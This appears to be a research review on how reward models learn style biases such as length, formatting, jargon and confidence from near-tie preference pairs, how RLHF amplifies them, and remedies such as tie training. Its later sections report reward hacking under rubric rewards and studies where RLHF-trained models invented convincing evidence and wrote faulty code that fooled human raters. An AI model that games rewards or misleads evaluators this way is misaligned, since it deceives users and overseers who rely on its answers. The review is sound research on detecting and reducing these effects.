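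Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested what reward models learn from disputed pairs. They used the Reddit summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, some of which had labels from many raters. On one pair, 22 raters split 11 to 11, and on another, all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set spanning a range of agreement levels, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

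The low-agreement set produced the least accurate reward model by a clear margin, and the set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate one. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for each reward model at its most accurate point in training. A correlation of 1 means the same order as the experts, and 0 means no relation.

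| Agreement in training data | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that developers shouldn't aim for the highest possible agreement, because very easy comparisons may teach the reward model superficial signs of quality. Their results support this for coherence and relevance. But the reward model trained on a range of agreement was much worse than the high-agreement one at recognising summaries faithful to their source, so whether a range is better depends on what a developer wants the score to measure. The study covers one task and small datasets, and the random selection had nearly the same spread of agreement as the deliberately varied one, so differences between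 those two may be due to chance.

The poor result for low-agreement pairs fits the coin-toss case, in which a reward model learns almost nothing from near-ties. It doesn't show what happens when raters break ties consistently, because those near-ties would go into the high-agreement set along with pairs that really differ in quality.

### How few pairs are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added consistently labelled near-ties to a dataset and measured what a reward model learned from them. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. They kept the pairs whose scores differed by more than a threshold, then deleted every sample containing bold text or lists. To make the near-ties, they took answers that used bold text or a list, removed that formatting, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. After training,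 they tested the reward model on 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, where the two answers differed only in that formatting.

| Near-ties added, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original data had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. Under these conditions, very few near-ties are needed to teach a reward model to favour formatting.

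The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Every added pair was labelled in the same direction, a lean of 100%. The researchers had also deleted all other formatted answers, so there were no clear pairs in which a plain answer beat a formatted one to reduce the weight on formatting. If near-ties with a lean of 100% made up 0.7% of the worked example, where length varies freely in the clear pairs, the length weight would be only about 0.04. Rare kinds of formatting are closer to the experiment than length is. Fewer than 2% of answers in the preference datasets that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined contained bold text, so a typical dataset has few clear pairs that could correct a preference for bold.

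The percentages also measure how often the formatted version scored higher and give little indication of how much higher. When two answers have the same content, any positive weight on formatting makes the formatted one score higher every time. A reward model with a length weight of 0.04 would score the longer of two equally good answers higher in 100% of pairs, but an answer that was a full unit worse would need an extra 5,500 words to outscore the better one.

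Ordinary data had a similar effect without any additions. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs without deleting the formatted answers, it scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of test pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%. UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4's scores, so these results aren't evidence about how humans break ties. The researchers also tested several published reward models, and the results varied widely. FsfairX scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs but the emoji version higher in only 15%. A later version of FsfairX, which its developers had retrained to remove other biases, favored lists more often than the original did (84% compared with 68.5%).

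### Reward models and people judging the same rewrites

Reward models can prefer features that people slightly dislike, which suggests that they do more than reproduce the raters' average taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that each rewrite exaggerated one feature. They then measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and with those of people who judged the same rewrites. Averaged over length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

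Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models' preference for lists was close to people's, but on jargon, where the training data showed a weaker preference, their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs.

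Part of the difference may come from how the study counts preferences. If a reward model learned the 54.4% lean for jargon exactly, it would score the jargon-filled answer only 0.18 higher, but it would do so every time, and the study counts each case as a full preference. The model would therefore look more extreme than the raters. This wouldn't explain why the average correlation for people had the opposite sign.

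Exaggeration could explain that. In one rewrite, the benefits of exercise include "hemodynamic homeostasis". A rater may take a few technical terms as a sign of expertise but find a whole answer in that style unreadable. If the reward model has learned to score jargon higher and its training data contain few extreme cases, the score may keep rising with more jargon even after a person would start to like the answer less. Something similar happens in the worked example when an answer is 400 words longer and the training data contain only gaps of 100.

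Stiennon and colleagues had already found in a 2020 edit test that a reward model gave length more weight than people did. Both studies show that reward models can rely on cues more than people do, but neither separated near-ties from clear pairs in the training data, so they don't show that tie-breaking is the reason. A developer could test this by training two reward models on the same pairs, but randomizing the labels on known near-ties for one of them. Tie training, a proposed remedy, works much like randomizing those labels.

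### Tests that set style against correctness

A reward model can prefer the more elaborate of two equally good answers and still never prefer a wrong one. Testing whether style outweighs correctness requires pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built such pairs in *RM-Bench*, using 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three versions: a short summary, a detailed plain text, and a detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairings per prompt. The correct answer is more elaborate in the "easy" pairings, the styles match in the "normal" ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the "hard" ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the same test, notes that a reward model responding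 only to content would do well on all three.

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and most did far worse on the hard pairings. The table shows how often four of these models scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
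| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average, but it did slightly worse than chance in the hard pairings. It chose the correct answer in 28.4% of the hard pairings in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR showed the opposite tendency and did best when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

Even a small preference for style can produce such results. Liu, Yao and colleagues give an example in which one reward model scored three statements about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, making the first two statements a near-tie, so a few extra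 words were enough to rank a wrong answer first. Low scores in mathematics and code may have the same cause. The Skywork model averaged only 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code over all nine pairings, so its scores often didn't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a small preference for style could decide the ranking.

The hard pairings also change more than style. In the chat category, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones about 400. A reader might knowingly prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence. This preference matters less in mathematics, where the short solutions already average more than 300 tokens and people mainly need the right result. Yet mathematics is one of the categories where the Skywork model did worst.

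In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on the hard part of RM-Bench before trying to correct them. The models averaged 52.5%, ranging from 44.6% to 60.0%, and the highest score came from a small, later-generation Skywork model. These scores are probably higher than the earlier paper's partly because the researchers selected or averaged the pairs differently, since two models that seem to appear in both papers scored 10 and 13 points higher in the later one.

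Liu, Miao and colleagues also built a test from the 140,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that LMArena published, using only votes that went against the longer or more formatted answer. The same five reward models matched between 20% and 51% of these votes, with an average of 33%. Selecting such votes lowers the score of any reward model that has learned a real tendency among voters, because it leaves out the votes that followed that tendency. The reward model in the worked example matches 84% of all choices but only 67.5% of those won by the shorter answer, whereas a model without a length weight would match 80% of those. The five models' average of 33% is lower still, which suggests that they either give style more weight than the model in the example or recognise quality less well.

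Whether a reward model learns to favor or penalize a style depends on how developers collect and filter their data. The four newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* did worse on verbose solutions, and the paper suggests that their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Tie-breaking could also teach a model to penalize length. If the raters in the worked example chose the shorter answer in 75% of near-ties, the length weight would be −0.69, and a short wrong answer could outrank a much longer correct one. NVIDIA's instruction to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers tends to lower the length weight.

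But the newer models still rewarded confidence. All five reward models in the same study scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer with an admission of doubt. When a correct answer began with words like "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average.

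## How a reward for style changes what a model writes

A reward model's preference for style affects users only after developers train a policy on its scores. How much the policy's writing then changes depends on how heavily the reward model weights style and how much the policy's answers vary. If the policy's answers to a question are all equally correct but differ in length, training can raise the score only by making the answers longer.

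### How far style and quality move

Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), apart from rescaling. Suppose that quality and length each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the starting model's answers to a prompt, and that neither predicts the other. If the score is r = a · quality + b · length, the multiplier splits into one factor for quality and another for length. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its centre and leaves its width unchanged, so for each trait

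shift in the average = weight × variance / β

The reward model in the worked example had weights of 2.38 on quality and 0.69 on length, where one unit of length is 100 words. If both variances and β are 1, average quality rises by 2.38 units and average length by 0.69 units (69 words), so length rises 0.29 times as much as quality.

Now suppose the answers are more alike in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance is then 0.09, so quality rises by only 0.21 units. Length still rises by 0.69 units, which is 3.2 times as much, and this ratio doesn't depend on β. The reward model is the same in both cases, but length accounts for 8% of the gain in score in the first case and 48% in the second.

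In the second case, the policy's answers are nearly equal in quality, as is likely when a capable model answers an easy question. As models improve, training with the same reward model could therefore change their style more and their quality less, unless their answers also become more alike in style.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training rarely reaches. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, it predicts an extra 1,380 words, but its assumptions of a bell curve and a constant length weight aren't realistic that far out. Some developers also leave out the KL penalty. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an RLHF stage of about 800 steps with the KL coefficient set to zero, where the formula gives no finite answer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that during training the policy stays close to its starting point if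 the scores of its answers vary little. The bell curve may also understate the danger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve.

Quality and length are also rarely independent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result for any measurable trait of an answer. When optimisation is weak, the trait's average shifts by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Suppose that length and quality both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Length then rises by 1.88 units, of which 1.19 come from the weight on quality. Those 1.19 units would remain even if the reward model ignored length, so longer answers after training don't prove that the reward model favours length.

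For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a bulleted list, the size of the change depends on how often the starting model already uses it. A scoring advantage that raises the share of answers with lists from 50% to 88% would raise it from 2% to only 13%.

A model rewarded for style can still learn to write better answers. If length and quality are independent, average quality rises, but it may rise less than it could have. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the policy at a chosen KL distance from the starting model. At a fixed distance, quality in the second case rises 28% less than it would if the reward model ignored length. Average quality falls only if longer answers already tend to be worse. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.2, for example, the correlation between length and quality would have to be below about −0.7 for average quality to fall.

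### A reward that measured only length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023, revised 2024), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers. In Stack, which uses questions from Stack Exchange, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each prompt, with instructions that made one worse.

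To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. The gain within bands is the part of the total gain in reward that the policy achieved without writing longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
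| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and only about 2% was not due to length. That figure is a rough estimate because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from writing more.

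WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. But the scores of the reward model trained on their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and the policy's answers more than doubled in length. The reward model predicted only 61.5% of the raters' choices, so it had probably learned too little about quality to offset the effect of length on its scores.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' predictions during training. In most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed nearly equal throughout training. The models made confident predictions mainly where they could follow length, and many of those predictions were wrong. These results are consistent with most pairs being near-ties and length being the easiest pattern to learn, but the pairs may also have differed in ways that a small reward model couldn't detect.

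The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length, with the highest score at a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The resulting policies still beat the starting models about as often as the policies trained on preferences did.

The judges in these comparisons were simulated raters based on OpenAI models, which may have favored longer answers. That bias can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, its win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%. The experiment therefore shows that the learned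 reward models achieved little beyond what a length target could, but it leaves open whether the longer answers were better.

None of the interventions worked on all three datasets. Changes to the PPO stage usually produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but these were still longer than the starting model's. Rescaling the rewards worked well on WebGPT, where answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, but on RLCD they won only 41%. A direct penalty on length kept the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack.

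Changing the preference data had the best single result. On Stack, the researchers balanced the pairs so that the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer. The policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, however, the reward model was right only 52.6% of the time after balancing, and on RLCD its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

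PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores fell slightly as answers got longer, and training with PPO on those scores didn't lengthen the model's answers. This makes sense, because a short refusal is often harmless.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models show the same growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) applied RLHF to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, and the average length of its answers doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When they reduced the reward for answers that were long compared with others to the same prompt, answers averaged only 1,178 tokens, and the model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So most of the improvement didn't require longer answers.

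In reasoning models, the extra length may be in text that the reward model doesn't score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses quickly became longer during RLHF, mainly in the reasoning before the answer. The reward model scored only the answer, so a reward for long answers can't directly explain that growth. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that, in training that mixed checkable tasks with RLHF, the final answers also became considerably longer until the developers strengthened the length penalties.

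DPO can also make answers longer or shorter, depending on the preference data and on what the starting model already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of labelling the same responses. Training on GPT-4o's preferences gave answers about 200 characters longer than training on a rule that preferred the response from the larger model. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO cut the average answer from 1,254 to 921 tokens for one starting model and from 580 to 533 for another, and both models won more comparisons.

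Evidence on formatting is thinner. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote essays on ten topics. The base version used 28 Markdown features in total and the tuned version used 5. If preference training always added formatting, the tuned version should have used more. However, the sample is small, essays need little formatting, and instruction tuning includes more than preference training. On tone, the GPT-3 comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that models express more certainty after RLHF, but those models are now old.

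### Whether correctness suffers

Longer answers can be more accurate. In one WebGPT example from the paper by Singhal and colleagues, the model had to say which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, it answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and went through the other options. The longer answer is better overall, but in the added explanation the model wrongly claimed that a magnetic force between the two metals would separate them.

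*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that longer answers help only up to a point. It trains a model on new facts and then tests it with questions. After ordinary DPO, the model answered in about 15 words, without reasoning. With the modified method, it first recalled the relevant article, which raised the average to about 200 words at its best point in training. It correctly answered 443 questions that the other versions missed, and the recalled text usually contained the answer. With further training, the average reached 382 words, and some responses gave the answer and then repeated one sentence until they reached the length limit.

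In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks one by one. The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. AI judges given the rubrics preferred the trained model, but the same kind of judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and less concise.

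The researchers suggest that most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including a particular point, so adding claims could raise the score even when some were wrong. In the formula, length and accuracy can become negatively correlated because each added claim is another chance of error. The evidence shows that a reward for thoroughness can lower accuracy, but it is correlational and comes from AI judges, and the reward came from rubrics rather than raters' choices.

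Preference training can also conflict with explicit instructions. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF improved answers by discouraging verbosity and repetition, but scores fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows strict, checkable instructions. The developers mainly blame an overlap between the training and test prompts, though they add that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions.

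### Wrong answers that raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it twice, once with a reward model built on judgements of such arguments and once with a general one built on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for each one that passed the two simplest tests.

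Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
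| Raters' errors before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' errors after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the general reward, it went from about 52% to 50%. The last two rows cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the differences there aren't due to one version facing harder questions. Raters didn't try less hard after training either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

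The trained reading model's arguments became more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests. Its code also became harder to read, so attractive presentation can't explain why raters approved it. Raters judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between nearly equal ones. The study is therefore about any error that raters miss, a wider problem than style. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's answers misled raters much less often.

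Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiments. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the policy, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, because it lacked the information it needed and wasn't rewarded for accuracy.

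Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they also found cut-off text in the programming task. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that the original experiment shows how often it does so in practice.

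Wen and colleagues replied on the discussion site LessWrong, in the version titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting off text is common in RL training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Their data give this some support, since before training, raters with the passage were right only 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those raters could still look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model couldn't do.

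The original study and the rerun both fit the variance formula. If the reward model can't detect correctness, it gives correctness almost no weight, and training only makes answers sound more plausible. Once it can check answers against the passage, correct answers become an effective way to raise the score. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where raters can't check the substance.

### Where preferences still decide

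Much of the training in mathematics and code now uses rewards based on automatic checks. A program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs tests, so a wrong solution gets no reward, however polished it is. Reasoning can still become longer, but Li and colleagues attribute this to models writing long chains of thought for a slightly better chance of being right. The checks can also be too weak. Wen and colleagues trained their programming model with two simple tests, which missed many errors.

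Many requests have no answer that a program can check. Mahmoud and colleagues name medicine, science and instruction following as areas where quality has several dimensions. Developers often use AI judges in these areas, and it is again unclear whether longer answers are better. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training with AI judges lengthened answers from about 1,900 tokens for legal questions and 2,400 for financial questions to about 4,900 for both. The paper does not establish whether the extra text was useful elaboration or padding.

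Recent general-purpose models are also still trained partly on preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron-Cascade* both include an RLHF stage, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* combines RLHF with checkable tasks. Human influence is often indirect because a reward model or an AI judge makes the comparisons during training, but either can pass on a preference for style.

Preference training can also affect later training on checkable tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its unfiltered preference data favoured longer answers. Controlling for length during DPO lowered benchmark scores at first but produced a better model after reinforcement learning. Without this control, the style may persist through later training, because a checker that grades only the final answer gives the same reward to a plain correct solution and an elaborate one.

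## Ways to stop near-ties from teaching style

Developers can penalise length while training the policy, but by then the reward model has learned to favour longer answers. They can act earlier by changing what raters record, which pairs enter the training data, or how the reward model computes its score. Each remedy requires developers to know something in advance, such as which answers are equally good or which cue raters favour.

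In the worked example used to compare the remedies, 40 of every 100 pairs are near-ties, and the longer answer wins 75% of them. The reward model learns a weight of 2.38 on quality and 0.69 on each extra 100 words, so about 340 extra words offset a one-unit drop in quality.

### What raters record

Developers can let raters declare a tie. If raters did so for every near-tie and the developer removed those pairs, the length weight would fall to zero. But raters will probably declare only some of the ties, and the effect then depends on which raters do so. Suppose the 75% comes from two equal groups of raters, one that always picks the longer answer in a near-tie and one that picks at random. The second group has more reason to declare a tie. If everyone in it does and the developer discards those pairs, the longer answer wins all 20 remaining near-ties. The length weight then rises from 0.69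 to about 1.17, and about 230 extra words make up for one unit of quality.

Discarding ties raises the length weight because near-ties decided at random were keeping it low. A reward model with a large length weight predicts that the longer answer will usually win, and each near-tie won by the shorter answer counts against that prediction. If the developer instead treats each declared tie as an even split, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, the weight stays at 0.69. A tie button can therefore make the problem worse if the developer discards the ties and the raters who most favor length don't use it.

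A tie label also hides small differences in quality. OpenAI researchers agreed far more often on hard pairs of summaries after discussing them. Many close calls may therefore have a better answer that raters would find with more effort, but a tie button lets them stop before they find it.

Developers can also ask raters how strong each preference is, then discard the weak ones or give them less influence. If the developer counts each near-tie in the example as a quarter of a pair, the length weight falls to 0.32. This requires raters to mean the same thing by each grade, and they may not. In NVIDIA's data, raters supervised by one company gave stronger grades than those supervised by another. Grades also don't help when a persuasive answer makes a rater confident in the wrong choice, because that pair keeps its full influence.

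Discarding weak preferences loses more information than reducing their influence. A rater may record only the weakest preference between two summaries of a bridge closure when one mentions the diversion route and the other doesn't. If the developer drops all such pairs, the reward model has fewer chances to learn that small omissions matter. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did better with low-confidence labels than without them.

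Instructions can also counteract a cue known to sway raters. OpenAI's length budget for book summaries and NVIDIA's rule of preferring the shorter of two tied answers were meant to do this for length. The developer has to know which way raters lean and roughly how strongly, because a rule that is too strong will teach the reward model to penalise length.

### Pairs that separate length from content

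Developers can keep the raters' choices and add pairs that separate style from content. In ordinary data, the two answers often differ in both length and content, so a reward model can't easily learn which difference the rater responded to. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, create some pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content.

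This method requires the developer to identify the cue and change only that cue. That is easy for bold text, which a program can remove, but harder for length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model lengthen a sentence about exercise, the result also contained new advice. If a developer treated the two versions as equal in content, the reward model would learn to ignore the advice as well as the extra words.

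*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works without naming the cue. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, the method takes two answers written for other prompts and labels them as a tie for the current one. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, for example, one answer might be a bulleted guide to growing tomatoes and the other a single sentence on how to boil an egg. Neither answers the question, so a reward model that scores the guide higher is probably responding to its presentation.

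The developer only needs to know that both answers are irrelevant, which is almost certain if the prompts are about different subjects. But the answers differ in content as well as style, so these ties can affect how the reward model scores content. A flexible reward model might also learn to ignore layout only when an answer is off topic, and still reward it in relevant answers.

### Separate scores for length and quality

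A developer can also change the reward model. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains it to produce separate scores for length and quality, then uses only the quality score to train the policy. Style control in chatbot rankings similarly estimates the effect of length in order to remove it.

The developer needs a cue that a program can measure, and a confident tone is harder to measure than length. The method can also remove too much. If better answers are usually longer, a quality score uncorrelated with length must underrate some of them. This may be why a split of this kind agreed with raters less often in Bu and colleagues' tests.

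A later approach, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (2025), trains the reward model to distinguish requirements about length from preferences about content. A request for an answer "in under 50 words" makes length part of what the user wants, and a reward model that ignores length can't detect whether an answer complies. The approach deals only with length, so a developer worried about bullet points or emojis would need another remedy.

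### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose a change to the training data called tie training. The developer collects pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, picks each winner by coin toss, and adds these pairs to the ordinary training data. The loss stays the same, so the method works with DPO or an ordinary reward model.

Labelling near-ties at random pushes the reward model towards scoring both styles equally, because the logistic loss is convex, which means its slope gets steeper as a prediction gets more wrong. Suppose the model scores the longer of two equally good answers one point higher. If a coin flip makes the longer answer the winner, training widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. If the shorter answer wins, training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. Both labels are equally common, so on average the gap narrows until it reaches zero, where both pushes have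 a strength of 0.5 and cancel out.

Quality adds nothing to the gap between the scores of two equally good answers, so training can close the gap only by reducing the weight on style. The same training corrects a reward model that dislikes length, by raising its negative weight on length towards zero. Training on pairs in which the longer answer always loses would also reduce a preference for length, but it would keep lowering the weight past zero and could teach the model to prefer shorter answers.

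Suppose the developer adds about 43 ties to the 100 pairs in the worked example, so that ties make up 30% of the data. In each tie, one answer is 100 words longer than the other. The length weight falls from 0.69 to 0.39, and the number of extra words needed to make up for one unit of quality rises from 340 to 580. The predicted chance that a bad answer beats a good one that is 400 words shorter falls from 59% to 33%.

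The benefit depends on how much the tied answers differ in style. If quality and style are uncorrelated in the ordinary pairs, the approximate formula from Moya and colleagues becomes

style weight = (2/β) · α · m_s / (α · S + (1 − α) · T)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs and T is the average squared style difference in the ties. As before, m_s is the average difference in style between chosen and rejected answers, and S is the average squared style difference in the ordinary pairs. Ties with random labels add nothing to m_s, but they add T to the denominator. Tripling the difference in length makes T nine times as large. In the worked example, 43 ties with a difference of 300 words would reduce the length weight to about 0.09.

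Ties can also correct the weight a reward model puts on quality. When style and quality are correlated in the ordinary data, the model may attribute some of quality's effect to style. Moya and colleagues simulated such data and compared the learned quality weights with those a model would learn from the quality features alone. At the largest share of ties, the distance between the two sets of weights was about a fifth of what it was without ties.

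The proof that ties reduce reliance on style assumes that the model scores answers by a weighted sum of features, that the score gaps are small, and that the data meet a further technical condition. A language model doesn't work exactly like this, so the researchers also tested the method on one.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues added ties to the training data in their hotel experiment. In that experiment, better hotels also tended to have irrelevant attractions, such as newer buildings and larger lobbies. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with ties added.

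The researchers made each tie from two hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, they gave one hotel, chosen at random, the most attractive irrelevant features and the other the least attractive. In "non-informative" ties, the slightly better hotel also had slightly more attractive irrelevant features, as in the ordinary data. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel when better hotels had more attractive irrelevant features (as in training), when those features were unrelated to quality, and when better hotels had less attractive ones.

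| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 percentage points when the correlation was reversed and did not lower it when the correlation was kept. In a separate test that varied the share of ties, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 64% with no ties to 86% when half the data were ties. About half of this gain came from the first 10%, so even a small share of ties may help.

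The models trained with ties had about 2,100 more training pairs than the model without them, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. Two results count against this. The non-informative ties added the same amount of data but helped much less on reversed pairs. In the experiment with a smaller neural network, more ordinary data didn't raise accuracy on reversed pairs above about 25%, but making a quarter of the pairs ties raised it to about 70%.

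For informative ties, the model's accuracy with the correlation removed was the lowest of the three figures. If the model still had a simple preference for newer buildings and larger lobbies, that accuracy should have fallen between the other two. The test with the correlation removed may have been harder for some other reason, so it is safer to compare models on the same test than to compare results across tests.

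### Choosing which ties to add

Good ties may be expensive to produce, and some are more useful than others. A model learns nothing from a tie between two answers it already scores equally. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, therefore first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then uses it to score a large pool of ties and keeps the ties whose two answers differ most in score.

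Large gaps are useful because they produce a stronger push and suggest that the answers differ in a feature the model relies on. If the style differences in the pool follow a bell curve similar to that of the ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. A tie with a gap of 2 is then expected to help about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

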